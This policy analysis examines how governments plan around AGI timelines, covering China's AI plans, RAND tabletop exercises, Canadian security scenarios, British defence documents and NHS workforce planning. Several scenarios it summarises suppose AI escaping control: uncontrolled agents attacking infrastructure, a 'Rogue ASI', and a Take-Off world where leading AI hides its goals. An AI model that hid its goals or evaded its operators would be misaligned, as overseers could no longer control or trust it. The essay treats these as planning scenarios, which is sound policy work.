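China's national plans contain many more dates than American ones, but the dates are for adoption, industry size and China's rank among other countries. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In August 2025 it added guidelines known as "AI Plus", which aim to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Neither document is a statute, but both instruct ministries and local governments, whose officials know their superiors may judge them on the results.

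| Plan | Year | Main goals | What they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 2020 | Keep pace with leading countries, core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | Rank and revenue |
| 2017 plan | 2025 | Major advances in theory, some technologies world-leading, core industry above 400 billion yuan | Rank, research and revenue |
| 2017 plan | 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation, core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Rank and revenue |
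| AI Plus | 2027 | More than 70% take-up of new smart devices and AI agents | Adoption |
| AI Plus | 2030 | More than 90% take-up | Adoption |
| AI Plus | 2035 | An "intelligent" economy and society | No clear measure |

The 2030 goal in the 2017 plan, the one foreigners most often treat as a date for AGI, is for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The goal concerns capability only relative to other countries, so China could meet it if the best systems in 2030 were just slightly better chatbots, or miss it even if an American company built AGI that year. The State Council wrote the plan only weeks after Google researchers published the transformer, so it can't reflect any view about today's models.

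The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo uses China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as evidence about the country's ambitions for AGI, which the goal doesn't mention. The memo attributes the goal to "President Xi's statements", but the footnote cites a translation of the State Council's plan. The memo also treats AGI and "intelligentization" as the same thing. In Chinese policy, "intelligentization" usually means using AI throughout an industry or an army, which can involve tools as simple as a factory camera that spots faulty parts.

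The AI Plus figures of 70% and 90% measure adoption, but the guidelines don't specify what they are percentages of. China could reach 90% with 2025 technology if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, but the figure is extremely ambitious if it means businesses that let agents carry out real work. By comparison, Spain's target for smaller firms is 75% by 2040.

On the stricter reading, the target also implies a rough assumption about capability, though one well short of AGI. Most firms won't hand work to unreliable agents, so a government that seriously expects 90% take-up in 2030 must think agents will be much more reliable by then.

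### Does Beijing plan for early AGI?

Chinese leaders have mentioned general AI without giving a date for it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing general artificial intelligence and to preventing its risks. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean human-level AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote it, most of which concerned large models, computing power and data. Translating the term as "AGI" each time would make both the Politburo's statement and Beijing's measures sound like plans for human-level machines.

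The Special Competitive Studies Project considers China better organised than the United States to pursue AGI. It points to two state-backed laboratories that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and notes that the United States had no national AGI programme by name. China also generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, which would help it run large AI clusters. However, private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China.

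Seven months after that memo, the think tank's chair, Eric Schmidt, took nearly the opposite view of Beijing's priorities. In an August 2025 *New York Times* essay, he and Selina Xu argued that China cares much less than Silicon Valley about surpassing human intelligence and much more about using the AI it already has. They worried that fixating on AGI would leave the United States behind in applying existing AI. The AI Plus guidelines, released a week later, fit their account well.

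Adoption and AGI could also be parts of one plan. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University described a programme to put AI into factories, shops and public administration, where it would learn from the real world. They see this as a possible route to AGI that depends less on ever larger language models. If they are right, a high adoption target is compatible with an ambition to build AGI, though it doesn't show that Beijing expects AGI early.

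The laboratories are the best evidence for a Chinese AGI effort, but they show interest in the goal without indicating a date. A state can fund an institute for a technology it expects to be decades away, as many governments have done with fusion power. The adoption targets are weak evidence against early timelines, because a government that privately expected AGI in 2029 would have good reasons to get firms used to AI first and little reason to publish the date.

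How Beijing allocates scarce AI chips would be better evidence of when it expects AGI, because chips given to one use are unavailable for another. If officials expected AGI within a few years, they would probably reserve much of the supply for one or two laboratories to train the most capable models. They would instead spread the chips among cloud providers that run existing models for ordinary firms if their main aim was 90% take-up by 2030.

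## Security planning

If China started a crash programme to build AGI, American officials would have to respond before they knew whether it could succeed. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, has rehearsed this situation in tabletop exercises, in which participants play senior officials during an invented crisis. The participants' advice depended heavily on how much time they thought they had.

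### Twelve months to AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims is AGI. The participants discuss options from their staff and recommend to the president how to respond.

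*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format the exercises share. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them in each turn. At the end, they reconsider their first decisions in light of what happened next.

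The players come from government, research, technology and industry. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND gives a fuller breakdown for another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency. Across its four runs, current or former officials took 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the other 33. One run had only one official among its 12 players. If the other scenarios drew a similar mix, the exercises are better evidence of how these debates unfold than of what a real cabinet would decide.

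RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. Smith and colleagues chose the short period because AI is improving quickly. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", but the choice of period still affects the results. Players facing a crisis next year can't recommend anything that takes five years to build, so they turn to funding, emergency powers and tools they wish the government already had. Setting the same crisis in 2035 would test whether officials had used the years before it well.

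### Why belief in a first-mover advantage leads to haste

Players in Two Moonshots first had to judge whether the technical claims were true, including China's 12-month schedule and the American company's claim to have reached AGI. Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

Two players who agree on when the company built AGI may still disagree about how long the government has to respond, because they define AGI differently. One may mean a system that can do most office work, and expect firms and armies to need years to reorganise around it. The other may mean a system that can quickly make itself far more capable than people, and think the government has weeks.

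Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks", which covers both players' meanings. They also think the threshold may be unknowable. If so, officials can't wait for proof that someone has crossed it, and the debate over timing will continue after AGI arrives.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage, a benefit to the country that gets there first, wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their reasoning makes sense if the advantage lasts. Suppose legal review, talks between departments and a vote on funding take nine months, and China will have AGI in twelve. If the winner keeps its lead permanently, a rough decision in the second week could be better than a sound one in the ninth month. If rivals catch up within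 a year or two, the same delay does much less harm, and the review is probably worth having.

The case for haste therefore depends on three guesses all being right, namely that AGI is close, that the lead will last, and that the emergency measures will speed things up. A lead can be short, as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. Review is also meant to keep officials from making their most likely mistake here, which is believing a false claim. The company in the scenario stands to gain public money if officials accept that it has AGI, and China's engineers may miss their 12-month target.

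Players also wanted the government to be able to assess claims about AI quickly and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies. I would put both ahead of any emergency spending, because they shorten the review without removing it and would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2045.

The players disagreed about which risk was greatest as well as about timing. Some worried most about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Others worried most about AI itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. An official who moved the expected arrival of AGI from 2045 to 2028 would make both groups feel more urgency but would not narrow their disagreement.

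### The Canadian scenarios

Canada can't win a race to AGI, so its security officials need to protect the country from systems that others build on their own schedule. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

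In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five possible rates of AI progress to 2030, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one). They chose five scenarios from the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Many companies and countries | Misuse, including cyber and biological attacks |
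| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI | Many companies and countries, mostly reliably | Arms races, accidents and people losing influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more companies or states | War between them |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five have superintelligence by 2030, but that does not reflect how likely they thought it was. They even included superintelligence under human control, which they consider highly unlikely on a short timeline, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

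The five scenarios leave out AGI itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would be a brief stage, because developers could run many fast copies of the first human-level system and reach superintelligence almost at once. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption, since limited computing power, the time experiments take and the need to check results could all slow progress. A security service might then spend several years dealing with AI that matches human experts but doesn't far surpass them, and the scenarios would not help it much.

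Cass-Beggs and da Mota's argument for acting now doesn't require AGI to be likely. They cite AI companies that expect AGI as early as 2027, while warning that companies have reasons to exaggerate, and note that prediction markets and some independent experts consider similar dates plausible. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too serious to ignore. The 5% is an illustration, but it isn't far-fetched, since forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's fairly cautious expert panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away.

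They also point out that changing 2030 to 2027 or 2035 would alter only the relative likelihood of the scenarios, not their content. But the date does affect which policies would work. An international agreement that takes eight years to negotiate is a reasonable response to superintelligence in 2035, but would come too late if it arrived in 2027.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing immediately, especially for the most challenging scenarios. They divide the measures into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the first kind and only draw up plans for the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible because superintelligence might arrive suddenly.

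I think the 5% argument is good support for having a plan for each scenario, but much weaker support for carrying out all of them. One bet for AI Stall is to remove regulatory obstacles to rapid AI adoption, while one for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on overall adoption, if needed. A government can prepare for both but can't do both at once. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" but give no costings, and their list runs from protecting whistleblowers to stockpiles and citizen defence brigades.

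Workshop participants who considered a single country with superintelligence thought that perception would matter most. A rival might attack because it believed the leader was about to become unbeatable, even if the leader's system didn't work. One contributor feared this could lead to nuclear war. A government that announces an early date for AGI could therefore add to the security risks it is preparing for.

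The Privy Council Office's role gives the exercise a more official audience than most think-tank reports have, but the findings are not Canadian policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call them preliminary, and the opinions are their own. Participants could comment on a draft, but they don't necessarily agree with the final text. The report cites an OECD paper from February 2026, so it was published at least ten months after the workshop, a long delay for a report that includes AGI within one or two years as a possibility.

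### From a date to a working defence

Whether a defence is ready when AI becomes dangerous depends on its lead time. In the British scenarios, AI that can do most remote work arrives between January 2029 and the end of 2030, or 27 to about 51 months after October 2026.

Officials have published timetables for measures like the ones they would need. Some are targets, so the real lead time could be longer.

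| Task | Official lead time | Finished if started in October 2026 | Ready by January 2029? | Ready by end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence of British public bodies | 8 years, from 2022 to 2030 | Already under way | No | Only if it stays on schedule |
| Guarded sites for AI models | 32 months for data centres on American federal land | June 2029 | No | Yes |
| Major British military equipment | 2 years to sign a contract | October 2028 | Contract only | Some early deliveries at best |
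| Commercial technology for British forces | 3 months to sign a contract | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| A written strategy for advanced AI | 13 months for the Pentagon's committee | November 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| A national emergency warning system | Nearly 10 years for British phone alerts | 2036 | No | No |

The British government's cyber security strategy of January 2022 gave public bodies until 2030 to become resilient to known vulnerabilities and methods of attack. If AI able to do most remote work arrived in January 2029, it could come up to two years before the last public bodies met this target. The target also leaves out unknown vulnerabilities, which a very capable AI would be most useful for finding.

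Security planning may need an earlier deadline than AGI. Even on the slowest British path, AI outperforms cybersecurity experts by 2030, and it already did so in part by late 2026. A hospital with 15-year-old software needs to replace it before AI becomes good at attacking it, which could happen years before AI can run the hospital.

The Robot Insurgency exercise shows why this work can't wait for a crisis. A cyber attack hits vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Until then, they don't know whether to prepare for war with China or ask for its help. Smith and colleagues report that players considered the two responses incompatible. Players wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly, secure communications, and backups for critical infrastructure,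 none of which can be built in a week.

Britain's timetable for moving to new encryption is a good precedent for setting a cyber deadline without knowing when the threat will arrive. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption, but in 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to plan their move by 2028, finish the most urgent parts by 2031 and complete it by 2035. It based these dates on how long the work would take. An equivalent timetable for AI would need earlier dates and would probably have to cover fewer systems.

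Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) studies what could happen if the American government took control of AGI development. It cites an earlier RAND finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights.

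That assistance would take time. As the closest official guide, I would use a timetable for buildings. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy offered 16 federal sites for AI data centres, including some where nuclear material is already under guard, and aimed to have the centres running by the end of 2027. On the same schedule, a project that began in October 2026 would open around June 2029, five months too late for the earliest British date but well before the end of 2030. The full measure could take longer because staff also need vetting and the software needs protection. Companies could, however, improve the security of their existing data centres much sooner.

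Securing model weights too late is especially harmful because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Theft also shortens a rival's timeline. If an American company builds AGI in 2029 and a Chinese rival is two years behind, theft moves the rival's date from 2031 to 2029. A government that speeds up AI development before it secures the weights may therefore speed up its rival's AGI as well as its own. For anyone who believes in a first-mover advantage, this is a strong reason to do the security work first.

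**Military procurement.** Britain's defence review recommends signing contracts for major platforms within two years, for upgrades within one year and for commercial technology within three months. These periods do not include delivery. BBC News' *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says* lists 12 nuclear-powered submarines among the review's recommendations, and the first are due in the late 2030s. Even on many cautious forecasts, AGI has a fair chance of arriving while the submarines are in service.

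Armed forces that expect rapid AI progress have reason to buy software in small amounts and replace it often, rather than buy everything sooner, because an AI system that the Ministry of Defence orders in early 2027 may be obsolete by 2029. They also have reason to leave room for new computers in submarines and to consider whether future sensors could detect the boats. Buying quickly makes testing more important. The Pentagon's January 2028 deadline for applying its assessment framework falls a year before the earliest British date, which leaves little time to fix any problems found in the assessments.

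**Emergency planning.** A written plan is the quickest of these measures to produce. Congress gave the Pentagon's AI steering committee just over 13 months after the law was signed to deliver its report. On the same schedule, a comparable British committee that started in October 2026 could finish in November 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the scenarios.

Systems that have to work during an emergency can take years to set up, even when they are useful and fairly simple. The British government tested emergency alerts on mobile phones in 2013 but didn't hold the first national test until April 2023. Much of that time probably went on deciding whether to build the system, so a determined government could go faster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among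 the capabilities that would help with AI-related threats. A government that wants such a surveillance network by 2029 can't spend several years deciding whether AGI is near enough to justify it.

Plans also have to cover practical details, such as how to shut down dangerous machines. Players in Robot Insurgency didn't know whether the government could do this without shutting down everything connected to the machines. The government would need a list of the machines, contacts at the companies that run them, and manual controls that still work. Officials could start the list this month, but fitting manual controls to a country's water systems could easily take until after 2030.

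### AGI in British defence and risk documents

British security documents have mostly set their time horizons without reference to AGI. The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), unlike the foresight reports, is a policy statement. Its stated purpose, which includes no AI milestone or date, is to identify the main challenges Britain faces in "an era of radical uncertainty" and set out a response.

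The strategy is designed to last for the current parliament, according to *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments*, an article by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. This parliament has to end by July 2029, so in the two British AI scenarios with the earliest changes, the next government could be writing a new strategy while those changes were under way. Reviewing in 2027 what the government needs to have ready for its successor would reduce that risk.

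Three outsiders led the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025*: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. They received 8,000 submissions, according to the government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*. The external review didn't bind ministers, but the government accepted all 62 recommendations, so the review now carries far more weight than a scenario report.

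The UK government's summary of the review gives war in Europe, Russian aggression, new nuclear risks and daily cyber attacks as reasons for a new approach to defence. AGI is not among them. The summary does argue more generally that whoever gets new technology to their forces "the quickest will have the advantage", and gives the example of drones in Ukraine, which both armies already use. This differs from the advantage of being first to AGI, because an army can copy a drone within months, while the argument for racing to AGI depends on nobody being able to catch up.

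AI still has a large place in the review's plans. The House of Lords Library describes a central proposal for an "integrated force" of people, conventional equipment, autonomous systems and AI. Such a force would be useful with the AI of 2026, and probably more so with better AI. The proposal doesn't cover what the forces should do if an ally or an enemy gets AGI first. The pathways in *Global Strategic Trends* also left out AGI, so the reviewers couldn't take an AGI scenario from them.

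The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of the emergencies it prepares for, and its format makes AGI hard to include. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each sudden risk, such as a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and rate its likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, so it gave AI no scenario or rating of its own.

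The register's 2023 edition assesses the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other emergencies over five. An assessment made in October 2026 would therefore cover an accident with very advanced AI in 2029, but not a terrorist attack using the same AI. Two years is reasonable for terrorists, whose plans change quickly, but too short for an attack that depends on a technology officials can see coming. A single scenario for AI that escapes its operators' control would fit the register's format well, and local emergency planners could use it even if nobody agrees on when AGI will arrive.

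### Preparing too late or fuelling a race

A government that waits for certainty could lose its cheapest defences. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that national security leaders rarely choose which crises they face, and argue for planning now for one driven by AI. Long lead times support their argument, since a 32-month building project or an eight-year cyber programme would finish too late if it began only when everyone agreed that AGI was two years away.

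Acting early is dangerous when it means racing to build AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race a serious risk to American security, particularly if states race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They instead propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on how the nuclear powers stabilised their rivalry during the Cold War. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic or attack first.

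Whether a crash programme is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 2 points. Leaving aside its monetary cost, the programme is worthwhile only if the benefit of being first is more than a tenth as large as the harm from the catastrophe. Someone who expects permanent dominance might accept that, but someone who expects a lead of a year or two and counts human extinction as a possible catastrophe almost certainly wouldn't. Another RAND report presents a mathematical model of the choice, which weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks so that policymakers can compare strategies. Perceptions matter because a government can start a race over an advantage that doesn't exist.

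Many security professionals are already uneasy about risking catastrophe to stay ahead in AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, and "at or above" includes people who thought the risk was just acceptable. The result is still notable because national security professionals usually argue for staying ahead.

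The measures that could provoke a race are mostly different from those that are dangerous to delay. A $200 billion programme to reach AGI in a year would threaten Beijing, but replacing old hospital software, sending phone alerts or putting better locks on data centres would not. Some measures fall in between, such as cyber tools that can both defend and attack, or an AI weapon that one side buys for protection and the other sees as preparation for war. For these, officials would have to weigh a rival's likely reaction as well as when AGI might arrive.

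Most defensive measures are useful even if AGI never arrives, so they are less likely to waste money. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to American security, and adversaries can already misuse existing AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a January meeting of members of Congress and security experts on "no regrets" actions. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, and don't depend on one milestone. Specialised measures are the most likely to waste money. For example, a large guarded data centre could stand half empty if progress slows, or a fleet of AI weapons could be out of date on delivery.

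## Health planning

Health ministries often have longer lead times than defence ministries. Britain takes about ten years to train a general practitioner (family doctor). Deciding how many medical students to admit in 2026 therefore involves a guess, even if unstated, about what AI will be able to do in 2036 and for decades afterwards.

The Department of Health and Social Care, which oversees the NHS in England, adapted the British AI scenarios for 2030 to health and social care in an exercise called the "AI Futures Deep Dive". The exercise openly assumed from the start that AI would be highly capable. Two of the department's officials supplied a case study of the method for the June 2026 report. It explains how the department chose its assumptions, but gives no findings on which policies failed when tested against them.

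### Taking capable AI as given

In the first phase, the department examined what each of the six critical uncertainties meant for health and care. It kept most of the framework but made high capability a fixed assumption.

| Uncertainty | Original scenarios | Health department's version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches people | Assumed to be high |
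| Distribution and access | How many companies and countries build the leading systems, and who can afford them | Whether health and care can deploy AI at scale, and whom they would depend on |
| Security | Whether AI stays under control, and how much harm malicious users do | Whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive |
| Adoption | How widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it | How deeply the system integrates AI, and whether this builds British capability or ties it to one platform |
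| Labour displacement | Whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them | Not listed |
| Global cooperation | Whether states agree on standards or race each other | Whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how far it influences standards |

According to the Government Office for Science, the department's reason was that the strategic question is "not whether advanced AI will exist" but how Britain deploys, governs and captures value from it. This is a sensible way to keep a workshop on topics the department controls. The department can't change when an American laboratory reaches a given level of capability, but it can change how hospitals buy software. Still, planners also need to allow for things they can't influence, as farmers do when they plan for a dry year.

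The department didn't list whether AI replaces or helps staff as a separate uncertainty, which is surprising for a service with more than a million staff. It later considered the workforce as one of the areas that AI would affect, but this omission makes it harder to test a hiring plan against both possibilities while keeping everything else the same.

Some of the new uncertainties are also British policy decisions, which the original scenarios leave out. If a scenario already assumes that Britain buys its medical AI from abroad, officials can't easily use it to test whether Britain should build its own.

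### Choosing and extending the scenarios

In the second phase, the department kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three assume advanced AI. It dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two in which progress slows.

"High capability" still covers a wide range. In the first two of the remaining scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, while in Take-Off it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The difference matters a great deal to a hospital, because an average person could learn to book appointments and follow up on test results but couldn't run a clinic. The department was right to keep both levels, but it therefore hadn't really settled the question of capability.

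The department then extended each scenario further into the future to test the health system under conditions that were "more extreme but still plausible". Hospitals and medical careers last for decades, so this is a useful addition to scenarios that end in 2030. But the case study gives no end year for the extensions, which makes them hard to compare with a dated workforce plan.

Analysts assessed each of the three scenarios using eight standard topics, or "lenses", divided into two sets. The first set covered capability and readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive positioning. The second covered effects on the health system, the care system, patient experience, the workforce and equity.

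One example is an AI that reads chest scans in Transformation Economy, where two American companies hold most of the market. Under value and sovereignty, officials would ask what the NHS could do if its supplier doubled the price. Under workforce, they would ask how trainee radiologists would learn if they no longer read routine scans. Under equity, they would ask whether hospitals with old computers would get the system years later than others. Using the same lenses for each future makes it easier to spot a policy that fails in all three.

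### Checking the scenarios by interview

In the third phase, interviewers asked clinicians, regulators, academics, officials, outside experts and people from the AI industry whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and dangers each might bring. Analysts then removed names from the transcripts, labelled passages by topic, such as "liability" or "staff trust", and grouped the labels into themes. The department used the themes to revise the scenarios.

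Coding makes it harder for a senior official or a memorable speaker to dominate the results, because analysts have to account for everyone's answers, but it can't show how likely a scenario is. Interviewees who are shown three futures with advanced AI may suggest improvements to those three without asking for a fourth in which AI disappoints. The case study doesn't give the number of interviews, and its list of participants doesn't mention patients, although patient experience was one of the lenses.

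### What the department lost by dropping the slow scenarios

The three remaining scenarios can't show how a health policy would perform if AI progress slowed. Suppose a hospital hires fewer clerks in 2027 because it expects AI to handle referrals by 2030. In all three scenarios, AI can do this. If AI could handle only the easy referrals in 2030, the hospital would have a backlog and too few clerks to clear it.

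There is a case for the department's choice. The AI in the two slow scenarios is substantially more capable than that of mid-2026, but officials may find it easier to imagine without a scenario exercise because it is closer to existing systems than the AI in the other three. A department with limited time may learn more from the futures that its plans fit worst. That argument is weaker for plans that count on future savings from AI, because slow progress would make those savings disappear.

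The department also lost the scenarios in which public attitudes limit the use of AI in health care. Public opposition deters some uses in Slow Burn, and cultural expectations do the same in Open Frontier. Job losses in health are limited in both. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, by contrast, AI-driven diagnosis, treatment and care plans have already improved care for many people.

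As in the original set, no scenario combines very capable AI with cautious hospitals, though that may be the most realistic future for health. The department could have written one, since it kept adoption as an uncertainty. Adding that scenario and a slow one would have raised the number of comparisons from 24 to 40, a modest amount of extra work given that the department's mistakes can take a decade to correct.

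### A medical student who starts in 2026

The usual route to becoming a GP in Britain is five years of medical school, two years of foundation training and three years of specialty training. A student who starts in autumn 2026 graduates in 2031, begins specialty training in 2033 and qualifies in 2036 if nothing delays her. All five British scenarios end at the close of 2030, when she is still in her final year of medical school.

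The middle column below summarises the Government Office for Science's description of 2030. The last column is inference, because the office does not discuss medical training places.

| Scenario | Described for 2030 | Inference for the training place |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Opposition limits some uses of AI in health care, and few health workers lose their jobs | Needed about as much as without AI, with less paperwork |
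| Open Frontier | Few health workers lose their jobs, and cyber attacks disrupt critical infrastructure | Needed, and she should be able to work when computers fail |
| Augmented Growth | AI improves diagnosis and treatment, and people stay involved in most tasks | Needed, but she supervises AI and spends more time on examinations and difficult conversations |
| Transformation Economy | Employers automate most remote work, entry-level hiring collapses, and demand for experienced experts holds | Probably needed for work in person, but her training posts are at risk |
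| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts, and most people approve its advice without fully understanding it | Her diagnostic skills may have little market value, but someone has to be able to check the AI |

The Transformation Economy scenario is the hardest for a workforce planner. Employers in that scenario still want experienced experts but hire few beginners, and medicine can only get experienced doctors by training beginners. Young doctors learn by taking histories, writing discharge letters and seeing simple cases. If AI does all of that from 2029, the NHS may have to pay trainees to do work it no longer needs from them so that it has competent GPs in 2036.

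In Take-Off, the leading AI hides its goals and controls critical systems, so doctors who can diagnose without AI are a useful safeguard, even if AI is usually better at diagnosis. They would be expensive, and a government might decide it needs far fewer of them than it trains today. If the same AI were trustworthy, the case for training as many GPs as now would be much weaker.

AGI is more likely to arrive during this student's career than during her training. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 60% by 2065, when she would be in her late fifties. If workforce planners consider only whether the NHS will need a new GP in 2036, they leave out most of the years in which AI could change her job.

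The government has to decide in 2026 how many medical students to admit, but it can wait until about 2033 to decide how many of them to train as GPs. It can wait because a school-leaver needs ten years to become a GP, but someone who is already a doctor needs only three. By 2033, it will know whether AI could do most remote work in 2029 or 2030, as the middle path assumes.

Cutting admissions too far is harder to recover from. If ministers cut the 2027 intake because they expected AGI, the shortage of new GPs would appear in 2037, and students admitted then to fill the gap would qualify in 2047. Britain has often filled such gaps with doctors from abroad, but the government's health plan would cap overseas recruits at 10% of new staff by 2035.

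### AI in the 10 Year Health Plan

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025) is the 10 Year Health Plan for England. The health secretary presented it to Parliament in July 2025 as a command paper. Although command papers have no legal force of their own, this formal status gives the plan more authority than the deep dive, which appears in a report that is explicitly not policy.

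In its health plan, the UK government calls the NHS "the best placed system in the world" to harness advances in AI and genomics. The plan's dates for AI are less ambitious. According to HTN (2025), a health technology news site, the government planned a new regulatory framework for medical devices, including AI, in 2026. It also planned to introduce validated diagnostic tools from 2027 and to make every hospital "fully AI enabled" within the lifetime of the plan, or by about 2035.

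None of these steps refers to AGI or specifies a level of capability AI must reach. "Fully AI enabled" could mean that each clinic has note-taking software, which hospitals could buy today, or that AI manages most of a patient's treatment. Clinics could meet the first definition even if AI progress stalled in 2026, but probably not the second, so the phrase does not show how much progress the government expects.

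The first large programmes mostly use existing tools. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, a July 2026 announcement by NHS England, covers two main kinds. An AI triage tool in the NHS App directs patients to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice, based on the symptoms they report. It should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028. Other tools turn speech from appointments into clinical notes.

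The evidence for note-taking tools is encouraging. In a pilot at a London emergency department, they saved clinicians an average of 47 minutes a shift, enough for each to see one more patient. A larger study estimated that giving the tools to 11,000 emergency clinicians could allow 9,000 extra consultations a day, or about 0.8 per clinician, close to the pilot's result. The evidence for triage is thinner, and a small basis for a national service, because it comes from a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, which cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%.

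NHS England expects £41 billion of benefits over ten years from a £10 billion technology programme that includes AI note-taking tools. Even if the estimate is too high, the savings from note-taking don't depend on when AGI arrives. The department has therefore been using one view of AI to plan its spending and a quite different one in its scenario exercise.

### The workforce plan's hidden assumption

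Assumptions about AI matter more in workforce planning, where the government wants fewer staff than it once expected to need. The trade publication Hospital Management describes the latest published plan, from 2023, as a 15-year programme to recruit and retain hundreds of thousands of additional staff, with a general aim of using more technology such as AI. The Labour government considers that growth unworkable. In its 10 Year Health Plan, quoted by the GP magazine Pulse, it rejects "the fiction that we can recruit endlessly more staff".

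Ministers announced the replacement in 2024, intended to publish it in summer 2025 and then postponed it to spring 2026. PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* reported on 3 December 2026 that publication was now expected in the new year. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so any estimate officials made that year of its effect on staffing needs rechecking.

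The Financial Times obtained a draft in May 2026. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, the draft claims that AI could "completely substitute" for some roles and describes the old recruitment targets as "a path to financial ruin". It proposes that staff numbers grow by 1.1 to 2% a year, compared with 2.6 to 2.9% in the 2023 plan. The final figures could be quite different, because the draft is not yet policy and a new health secretary, James Murray, has inherited it.

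These percentages imply a rough assumption about productivity. A hospital with 1,000 staff would have 1,293 to 1,331 after ten years at the old rates, and 1,116 to 1,219 at the new ones. For the smaller workforce to do the same amount of work as the larger one, each person would have to do 6 to 19% more than under the old plan.

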